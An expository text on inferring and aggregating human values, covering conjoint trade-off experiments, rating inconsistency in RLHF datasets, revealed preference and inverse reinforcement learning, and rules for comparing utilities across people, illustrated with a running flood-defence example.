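In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented options, vary the features at random, and ask which option they would choose. Suppose residents compare flood schemes that differ in yearly cost and in how many homes they save. If an extra $100 a year lowers the share of people choosing a scheme by 5 percentage points, and saving ten more homes raises it by 20 points, then residents as a group value saving ten more homes at roughly $400 a year. The researchers can separate the two effects because they vary cost and the number of homes saved independently.

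Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, used trade-offs to study aspects of life that often have no price, such as family happiness. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents first rated aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as four more points of family happiness or five more points of having their traditions honoured. The researchers drew the size of each change at random, from one to eight points.

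The weights come from a simple rule. Let M be the value to Ana of one more point of something, and Δ the number of points on offer. She chooses safety over nature if

M(safety) × Δ(safety) > M(nature) × Δ(nature).

If she is equally likely to choose two points of safety or six points of nature, the two sides are equal, so a point of safety is worth three times as much to her as a point of nature. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the researchers estimate a probability:

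P(chooses safety) = Φ( [ln(M(safety)/M(nature)) + ln(Δ(safety)/Δ(nature))] / σ ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 1/2 at zero. σ is larger for people whose answers are more erratic, and these people count for less in the estimated averages. When the two changes are the same size, the formula for Ana reduces to Φ(ln 3 / σ), so if she chooses safety 86 per cent of the time in such cases, σ is about 1.

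The main results use 574,282 choices by 896 people, covering 126 aspects of life. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Most other aspects to do with family, money and health were valued at 5 to 20 times the average. Satisfaction with life, which many researchers use as their main measure of well-being, was valued at only about twice the average. Status and global public goods ranked near the bottom.

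In a separate survey, the researchers asked people directly how important each aspect was. The ratings put the aspects in a similar order to the weights, with a correlation of 0.84. But the ratings rose with the logarithm of the weights, so each extra point corresponded to multiplying the weight by about the same factor. If Ana rates safety 8 and nature 4, safety could matter far more than twice as much to her.

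Trade-off weights also depend on what people already have. Ana might give flood safety a low weight because her house stands on a hill. For many aspects, an extra point mattered more to respondents who had less of that aspect. Benjamin and colleagues think this is largely because respondents' circumstances differed, rather than their tastes. Weights measured from small changes may therefore be a poor guide to decisions that would greatly change someone's life, such as relocation.

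The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents were not representative of Americans. They may also have preferred answers that made them look good. To check for this, the researchers asked which aspects people would be embarrassed to admit wanting. Their answers to this question accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the weights, and adjusting for them left the ranking much the same.

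### When one person's 6 is another's 8

Ana and Ben may feel equally safe at home, yet Ana ticks 6 out of 10 and Ben ticks 8 because he uses higher numbers. Trade-off questions avoid some of this problem. If all of Ben's points are half the size of Ana's, both sides of each choice shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between his weights stay the same. But the ratios change if he stretches the scale for safety and not for nature.

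To compare the ratings themselves, researchers can add calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing. This can be a vignette, a short description of a person or situation. For example, researchers could describe a house that floods every winter and one that has never flooded, and ask people how safe they would feel in each.

| Resident | Floods every winter | Has never flooded | Own house | Position of own house between the two |
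|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |

The last column is each person's rating of their own house minus their lower vignette rating, divided by the gap between their two vignette ratings. On this scale, Ana and Ben feel equally safe, while Chloe feels less safe than Ana, though both rated their own house 6.

The correction assumes that everyone pictures the same two houses and uses the scale for them the same way they use it for their own. If Chloe's kitchen flooded last year, the first house may frighten her more than it frightens Ben, and the analyst would mistake a difference in experience for a difference in how they use numbers.

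Benjamin and colleagues also corrected each person's ratings in their survey about the aspects, by subtracting the person's average and dividing by the spread of their answers. They calculated the average and spread only from questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the respondent's own life, such as whether people would be embarrassed to want something. They left out questions such as how eager the respondent was for more of something, because those answers also reflect real differences between people. Schwartz's centring lacks this safeguard, because it averages each person's ratings of their own values.

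Even a perfect correction would show only that Ana and Ben feel equally safe. Calibration can't settle whether safety matters equally to them, which is a question of interpersonal comparison.

### Answers made up on the spot

Ana may have had no view on the dam until someone asked her. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Others have found that people often construct a preference from whatever comes to mind while they are answering. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent death rate.

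Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to give answers such people would prefer. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining these ratings but have seldom asked whether the ratings express preferences at all.

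One dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. There were 683 cases in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in about 20 per cent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call the greeting ratings non-attitudes, and the Kanye West ratings a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

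The researchers found 44 cases in which ratings of the same exchange differed greatly, and classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also relies on their judgement of which exchanges anyone could have a real preference about.

They also found inconsistency in judgements of harm, where it matters more than it does for greetings. In PluriHarms, another dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. For requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71 per cent of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

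Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. This doesn't show that their scores were right, and part of the gap may arise because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

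Most of the paired harm ratings were fairly close, so people don't invent all their answers, but one answer to one question is still weak evidence of someone's values. An analyst can check it by asking again some weeks later, changing the wording, or reversing the order of the options. Cronbach's alpha can't replace these checks, because it compares answers to similar items, usually given in a single sitting. If Ben's answers imply a weight on safety of 0.4 one month and 0.7 the next, the analyst can record that range, as in the set of utility functions described earlier, instead of averaging the two weights.

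Letting people decline to answer also helps. Adding a "don't know" option can change survey results dramatically. Benjamin and colleagues let respondents tick a box saying that a choice made no sense and then give a reason, such as being indifferent or thinking that the two aspects always go together.

Repeating a question won't reveal that two people understand it differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent. Researchers can find such differences by asking people how they understood the question and why they answered as they did. When Sommer and colleagues tried out the new values questionnaire on 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now, so the team added "now" to the instructions.

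A more demanding remedy is to let people deliberate before they answer. In a deliberative poll, organisers question a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then question them again. If Ana changes her mind about the dam, she may have worked out what she values, or she may have gone along with the most confident person at her table. It would help to run several groups with different members and to ask Ana again months later. The analyst should keep both the answer she gave before deliberating and the one she gave after, because the first is better evidence of how she would vote tomorrow and the second is better evidence of what she would want if she knew more.

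## Inferring individuals' values from their choices

Ben says in a survey that safety matters most to him, but he has lived beside a river for ten years without flood insurance. An analyst might give more weight to his lack of insurance than to his survey answer, because he gives up nothing by answering a survey. But Ben may be uninsured because he cares little about safety, thinks another flood is unlikely, or keeps putting off the paperwork, and it is hard to know which.

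### From choices to utilities

The economist Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference, the classic method for inferring values from choices, in the 1930s and 1940s. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B cost no more, the economist infers that the shopper likes A at least as much as B. If prices then change and the shopper buys B although A is now cheaper, that suggests the shopper prefers B, which contradicts the first purchase. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, even across a longer chain of them, some utility function explains all the purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats Afriat's theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the AI researchers' name for working out goals from behaviour.

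Most people are not that consistent. Ana might pick the dam today and the wetland next week. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, allows for this by turning utilities into probabilities:

P(chooses A over B) = exp(u(A)) / ( exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) ).

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If Ana's utilities are 2 for the dam and 1 for the wetland, the probability that she chooses the dam is

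7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

An analyst works backwards from Ana's choices to her utilities. If she chooses the dam over the wetland 73 times out of 100, the dam's utility for her must be higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

Adding the same number to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, but doubling them raises it to 0.88. If Ben chooses the dam 88 per cent of the time, he may care twice as much as Ana about the difference, or he may care the same amount but choose less erratically. The formula fits both explanations equally well, so we can't tell from these utilities whether Ben cares more than Ana.

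*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and AI researchers separately reached almost the same formula. Economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that they know things the analyst doesn't, such as which train is always crowded. AI researchers often treat variation in people's choices as error. Developers also commonly use the formula to train language models, usually pooling many people's comparisons into one reward.

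### Inverse reinforcement learning

Some actions make sense only as part of a plan. Every autumn Ana carries her furniture upstairs, which she hates, because the river may flood in winter. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward:

1. List the situations the person can be in, the actions open to them, and where each action is likely to lead.
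2. Guess a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation.
3. Work out how someone would act if they wanted the highest total score over time, usually with later scores counting for less.
4. Compare that with what the person did.
5. Adjust the guess and repeat until the two match closely.

Suppose carrying the furniture takes Ana one unit of effort, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a flood that would ruin it. The effort is worthwhile if the furniture is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units. If she puts the chance at 5 per cent, the furniture must be worth more than 20 units. The same behaviour therefore implies very different values depending on what she believes.

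Inferring a reward takes more work than predicting behaviour directly, but it can help when conditions change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past variation in the tax gave little evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application of this approach that they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

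Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that scores every action zero fits anything a person does, because it makes all actions equally good. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several extra criteria that researchers use to choose among reward functions. They also tested their method on simulated drivers and found that correlations between values make it harder to learn how much weight a driver gives each one. If the quickest roads are also the most comfortable, an observer can't tell from a driver's routes which of the two matters to the driver.

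Behaviour reveals more about people's favourite options than about how they rank the rest. Chloe has stayed in her house through three floods, which suggests that she prefers staying to moving, but doesn't show whether she prefers the dam to the wetland. Asking her to compare pairs of options, including ones she would never choose, shows how she ranks the others.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the analyst assumes only that this person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, the analyst can easily find the favourite, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person likes everything else. Once the person watches only thrillers, their choices give no further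 evidence of how much less they like comedies. The analyst can estimate this better if the person keeps choosing at random in proportion to exp(utility), as in Bradley–Terry, and the analyst knows how erratic they are, because how often the person still picks a comedy then shows how much less they like comedies than thrillers.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from errors

All these methods assume something about how well people pursue what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. It describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees the actions but neither the reward function nor the planner.

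Suppose Ana buys flood insurance. Three different pairs predict this:

| What Ana wants | Score for buying | Score for not buying | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her house protected | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Her house ruined | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Buys insurance whatever the scores are |

The first two pairs give Ana opposite values and opposite ways of choosing, so they predict the same actions throughout her life, and observing her for longer can't show which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still be compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner.

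Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits Ana must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The pair in which Ana does all this whatever she wants contains hardly anything else, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original.

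A realistic account of Ana is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the result but don't prove it.

One of their examples is less far-fetched than the second row of the table. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but either would explain her decision.

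Most people would settle the question by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. That works only if they assume she acts sensibly when she knows the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and cannot be learned from observation alone.

The most common normative assumption is that people usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. This rules out the possibility that Ana wants her house ruined, but it leads to wrong inferences when mistakes are systematic. If Ben puts off buying insurance every year, a model that allows only random mistakes will imply that he doesn't want it. Some researchers have therefore built models that estimate people's preferences and their short-sightedness together. If Ben signs at once when an agent calls with the form already filled in, such a model could attribute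 his years without insurance to procrastination.

Someone still has to decide which patterns count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. Some people think the common pattern in Allais's lottery choices, described earlier, is an error, while others think it is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

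We can dismiss the wildest explanations of people's choices by assuming that people are fairly competent at simple, familiar tasks, so the theorem doesn't make inference from choices hopeless. But there are still several reasonable explanations for why Ben has no flood insurance, and they call for different policies. If he is procrastinating, automatic enrolment might serve him well, but if he doesn't care about floods, he would be paying for something he doesn't want.

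### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

Armstrong responded by looking for preferences inside people's heads. In 2019 he published a research agenda for building one person's utility function, and explained the agenda in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

Armstrong starts from the partial preference, a judgement that one thing is better than another within a small mental picture of the world. Someone on their way to the cinema might picture the evening with and without a friend, leaving out almost everything else, and prefer it with the friend. Armstrong builds on these judgements because people who lie about their preferences or fail to act on them usually still picture one option as better. Counting that judgement as the real preference is a normative assumption.

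To use the judgements, an AI system would need to know what each mental picture is about. Armstrong's test is to check what the matching brain activity predicts. If researchers think a pattern of activity represents hunger, the pattern should predict that the person will soon eat. If it predicts something else, they have mislabelled it.

Armstrong then weights the partial preferences and combines them. By default, the method adds up preferences about the world. Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, are more fragile, so the method combines them in a way that avoids sacrificing any too heavily. People also have preferences about their preferences, which can change the weights. For example, someone who wants to eat cake now but also wants to be thin may want the long-term preference to count for more.

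Suppose Chloe's attachment to her home has a weight of 5 in favour of staying, and her fear of floods has a weight of 6 in favour of moving, so moving wins by 1. But Chloe also wishes this fear had less influence over her. If that wish halves the weight of her fear to 3, staying wins by 2, but if it cuts the weight by only a tenth, to 5.4, moving still wins.

Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function mainly because it would be stable. Someone without one might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, then stop when they notice they are going in a circle. Their final dessert depends on the order of the offers. He also argues that people with inconsistent preferences lose out, which puts pressure on them to become consistent. That argument is weaker for people whose preferences merely have gaps, since they can avoid such losses, as Ben could when trading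 between the dam and the wetlands.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, argues that much of the difficulty may lie in the agenda's first step, because the AI system must recover both the preference and the mental picture behind it. It adds that people are unreliable about how to combine their own preferences, and that some principles they endorse would be disastrous if carried out. Its broader objection is that the plan has many hand-designed parts, whereas in image recognition, large models that learned most of the structure themselves outperformed such designs.

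Another objection in the critique is that a system trained only to predict people may not find their values. Better prediction requires finer detail, such as cells and organs, while people think in terms like "healthy". Acting on either description may lead to the same choices today but different ones later. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might accept an artificial body, but someone who wants to keep their present organs would not. A commenter replied that AI systems will need to generalise well for other reasons, so this may not be a separate problem.

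Armstrong considers underdefined preferences the hardest problem. He imagines someone breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume that it is involuntary, so people may have no settled preference about this case for an AI system to find. This is one reason he advises against moving too quickly into worlds where familiar moral categories no longer apply.

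His plan does suggest a useful check. He says small changes to the rules for combining preferences should not lead to disaster, and an analyst could similarly test whether any conclusion stays the same under such changes. Chloe's result fails this test because it depends on how much a single wish reduces the weight of her fear. The analyst should record her choice between staying and moving as unsettled.

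### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

A less ambitious approach is to learn a grounding and weights for a short list of named values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, the source of the earlier train-route example, does this from people's choices. Each route gets a score for time, cost and comfort, with higher scores for routes that serve the value better. The weights add up to 1, and a route's total is

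total = w(time) × time score + w(cost) × cost score + w(comfort) × comfort score.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two options' weighted totals into the probability of choosing one over the other. Suppose a fast train scores 3 for time, 1 for cost and 2 for comfort, and a cheap one scores 1, 3 and 2. A traveller with weights of 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26 gives the fast train 2.66 and the cheap one 1.34, and chooses the fast train about 79 per cent of the time. A traveller with weights of 0.05, 0.89 and 0.06 gives them 1.16 and 2.84, and chooses the fast train about 16 per cent of the time.

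The researchers use three measures to judge a description of a whole society:

- **Coherence** is how often the grounding agrees with people's judgements about which option serves a value better.
- **Representativeness** is how often people's choices match the value system assigned to them, averaged over people.
- **Conciseness** is how often the two most similar value systems disagree about which option to choose. It is low if two groups are almost duplicates.

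More groups usually improve representativeness but reduce conciseness. The researchers therefore look for a high value of conciseness / (1 − representativeness), but only among groundings that are as coherent as possible.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it puts each person in the group whose weights best match their choices. Then it adjusts each group's weights, and the grounding all groups share, to fit the new members better. It raises the penalty for incoherence whenever coherence falls below the best level so far. This loop can get stuck on a poor solution, so the algorithm also keeps several solutions in memory and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group.

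The grounding and the weights have to be learned together because people's judgements about a value only put the options in order. Suppose the dam scores 1 for safety and 0 for nature, and the wetland scores 0 and 1. Everyone agrees that relocation comes between them on both values. Ben ranks the dam first, the wetland second and relocation last. If relocation scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for nature give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match his ranking. If it scores 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for nature, no weights produce his ranking, because any weights that put the dam above the wetland also put relocation above the wetland. Both sets of scores fit everyone's judgements, but weights can explain Ben's ranking only with the first set.

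### The Swiss train study

The researchers tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. A single value system for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of choices, and three value systems matched 84.5 per cent. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
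|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | about 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | about 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups seem to reflect real differences. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet in the time group 23 per cent were on business, compared with 9 per cent of everyone, and in the cost group 16 per cent were shopping, compared with 8 per cent of everyone. But each person reported only one kind of trip. Someone who pays for speed on the way to a meeting may look for the cheapest ticket when travelling on Saturday, so the weights may describe the trip more than the traveller.

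The researchers also relied partly on judgement to choose the number of groups. Their formula favoured two, but two groups matched only 81.5 per cent of choices, so they chose three. This does not settle whether a decision-maker should keep all three value systems.

### How comfort came to explain everything

The single value system for all 388 people put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost. Taken at face value, this would mean that Swiss travellers hardly care how long a journey takes or what it costs.

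A more likely explanation is how the researchers defined comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes but a longer interval. The researchers didn't define which route was more comfortable in those cases, so the algorithm could score comfort in whatever way best predicted people's choices. They suggest that this may be why comfort received nearly all the weight. If so, the comfort score partly reflected which routes people chose, whatever their reasons.

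The researchers also supplied the three values and used their own definitions to work out which route served each value better. No traveller said what comfort meant to them. The grounding's perfect coherence therefore shows only that the algorithm learned the researchers' definitions.

Two further tests show how much the weights depend on those definitions. When the researchers enforced the definitions less strictly, a single value system matched 89.5 per cent of choices, with weights of 0.15 on time, 0.35 on cost and 0.50 on comfort, but its scores for time agreed with the researchers' definition in only 64 per cent of cases. When they dropped the named values and fitted one flexible reward function for everyone, that function matched 96.4 per cent of choices.

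That last figure makes the three groups less convincing. If a single function fits everyone better than three sets of weights, some of the apparent differences between people may come from trade-offs they share but which fixed weights can't represent. For example, an extra ten minutes may matter more on a long journey than on a short one. The flexible function may also have partly overfitted the choices, so its advantage could shrink on new ones.

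A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on new choices by simulated agents. In one simulation, cars had to balance reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The 2025 algorithm matched 77 per cent of comparisons not used in training, while a new version, which keeps collecting comparisons as it learns, matched 91 per cent. The agents chose by fixed weights, so the errors came from the method, not from any complexity in the agents' values.

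An analyst using this approach in the valley should ask Ana, Ben and Chloe which options serve each value better, especially when the answer isn't obvious. For example, the analyst could ask Chloe whether her attachment to place is better served by a new house on the next street or by her old one behind a three-metre wall. If she can't say, the analyst could fit the weights once with each answer. If attachment to place gets a large weight with only one of the answers, the analyst can't tell from her choices how much it matters to her.

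## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Suppose the analyst has measured a utility function for Ana and another for Chloe, and trusts both. New plans show that the reservoir behind the dam would flood Ana's orchard, so she now rates the dam no better than doing nothing. She likes the wetland best, and moving house almost as much. Chloe wants to stay in her house, and only the dam would keep it dry.

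| | Dam (D) | Wetland (W) | Relocation (R) | Do nothing (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Adding up the columns puts the wetland ahead of the dam, 1.1 to 1.0. But the analyst chose to run both scales from 0 to 1. Doubling all of Chloe's numbers would describe her preferences equally well, and the dam would then win, 2.0 to 1.2.

### The missing number

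Let one unit on Ana's scale equal k units on Chloe's. The totals are then 1 for the dam, k + 0.1 for the wetland, 0.9k for relocation and 0.1 for doing nothing. The wetland always beats relocation and doing nothing, and it beats the dam if k is above 0.9. Ana's and Chloe's own choices don't depend on k, even among lotteries, so we can't determine k from their two utility functions.

Choosing k is an interpersonal comparison, which people make all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This person is comparing differences, meaning how much better off each friend would be with the ticket than without it. Comparing levels means judging who is better off overall. Adding up utilities requires only comparisons of differences, while a rule that gives priority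 to the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels.

If people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and we can compare their utility levels, we can also compare their utility differences. In the same way, if we know that 0 °C is as warm as 32 °F and 100 °C is as warm as 212 °F, we can work out that a difference of one Celsius degree equals a difference of 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that comparisons of utility between people are not scientific. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Ng, 2024) summarises his position as the view that nobody can see into anyone else's mind, so nobody can check whether Ana's gain is larger than Chloe's. Robbins's scepticism had limits, and in a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the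 economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

Ng replies that most people would agree that your wish not to be thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times stronger than my wish not to be bitten by a harmless ant. If so, some interpersonal comparisons make sense, and the rest may be hard but not meaningless. This seems right, but such an extreme case doesn't help much in the valley, where the analyst has to know whether k is above or below 0.9.

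### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's own reply to Robbins begins with the reasons why people's utilities differ. Ana and Chloe have different genes, upbringings and experiences. If we could list all of these in a set of characteristics R, a single psychological law V would give anyone's utility in any situation:

utility of person i in situation A = V(A, Rᵢ).

We know little about V, so we will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi argued that even a mistaken estimate is an estimate of something. He thought the difficulties were small for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes but might be insurmountable when judging, say, how much admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it, since they may be deceiving themselves.

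To connect V with preferences, Harsanyi and others used extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates them with two diners. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each can also compare eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Someone who ranks all such combinations has compared the two diners' levels, and someone who ranks lotteries over them has also compared differences between those levels. So if Ana prefers an even chance of being herself or Chloe with the wetland to an even chance of being herself or Chloe with the dam, her extended preferences imply that k is above 0.9.

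In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and pay, than a financial adviser, with an adviser's character and pay. He expects that an adviser would prefer the reverse. Each knows that the other is content, but they value different things in a life.

Harsanyi believed that such disagreements would disappear in a full enough description, because people subject to all the same causes would have the same preferences. Broome shows what is wrong with this using a person whose taste for comfort grows with age. Let c be comfort, e excitement and t the person's age:

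U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e.

The formula ranks combinations of comfort and excitement for someone of a given age. Its values at different ages can't be meaningfully compared, because how they differ depends on the way we chose to write it. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U (using natural logarithms) rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 4.01 at age 80. If we multiply the formula by 100/t, it describes the same choices at every age, but the result now falls from 9.63 to 5.02. So the rise in U doesn't show that the person wants to be older or is better off at 80.

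A complete psychological theory would have the same limitation. It could predict that Broome would rather be an academic and that the adviser would rather be an adviser, but it would give a different ranking for each set of causes and no way to choose between them. Someone would have to combine the rankings, and in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), Greaves and Lederman show that combining them leads to a problem like the one Kenneth Arrow found for voting.

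Extended preferences are still useful evidence where people agree. If most people who have lost both an orchard and a home say that losing the home was far worse, the analyst has a reason to set k well below 1.

### Rescaling by the spread of utilities

Another approach sets k from the pattern of each person's utilities, without relying on imagination. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss how to weigh moral theories against each other when someone is unsure which is true, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

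Each rule divides a person's utilities by some measure of how spread out they are. The oldest is the zero-one rule, which divides by the range, the gap between the best and worst options. Other rules divide by the gap between the best option and the average, or between the average and the worst. MacAskill and co-authors favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In practice this means dividing by its square root, the standard deviation. Chloe's mean is 0.3, so her standard deviation is

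√[(0.7² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 4] = 0.406.

Ana's is 0.476. The rules disagree about the valley:

| Divide by | Ana | Chloe | D | W | R | N | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best − worst | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Best − mean | 0.525 | 0.700 | 1.43 | **2.05** | 1.71 | 0.14 | 1.33 |
| Mean − worst | 0.475 | 0.300 | **3.33** | 2.44 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation | 0.476 | 0.406 | **2.46** | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

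The wetland wins on equal range and the dam wins on equal variance because the two residents' utilities are distributed differently. Ana has two options near the top of her range and two at the bottom, so all four are far from her mean. Chloe has one excellent option and three poor ones, and the poor ones are all fairly close to her mean. Her utilities are therefore less spread out than Ana's, though both have a range of 1, so dividing by the standard deviation stretches her scale more. The gap between her best and worst options becomes 2.46, while Ana's becomes 2.10, which brings k below 0.9.

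MacAskill and co-authors reject the two rules that use the mean and one extreme because they treat opposite preferences differently. A neighbour whose preferences are the exact opposite of Chloe's would have utilities of 0, 0.9, 1 and 0.9. It is hard to see why a person with one terrible option should have more or less influence than a person with one excellent option. But the gap from best to mean is 0.7 for Chloe and only 0.3 for the neighbour, so dividing each person's utilities by this gap would give the neighbour's more than twice as much weight as Chloe's.

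They object to the range rule with a case in which Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids all lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The other theory sorts nearly every action into two groups, permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the second theory as the worst outcome is on the first, while saving a family covers only a minute part of the utilitarian scale. So under the range rule Sophie should tell the truth, even if she were only 0.000001 per cent confident in the theory that forbids lying. Ana's advantage over Chloe under the range rule is a mild version of the same problem.

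### Equal say

MacAskill and co-authors judge the rules by a principle of equal say, that theories in which someone has equal confidence should have equal influence over decisions. Applied to residents, the principle would give each resident equal influence. They offer two ways of making it precise.

The first starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence. We can treat Ana's four utilities as a point in a space with one axis for each option, and measure how far she is from indifference. The nearest point of complete indifference gives every option her mean of 0.475, and the distance to it is

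√(0.475² + 0.525² + 0.425² + 0.475²) = 0.953.

With four options, this distance is exactly twice her standard deviation. Chloe's distance, 0.812, is also twice her standard deviation. Giving everyone the same distance therefore gives everyone the same variance.

This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we count only the largest difference on any one axis, the same argument supports the range rule. If we add up the differences along the axes, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. MacAskill and co-authors point out that only straight-line distance treats all directions in the space alike, but accept that this doesn't settle the matter.

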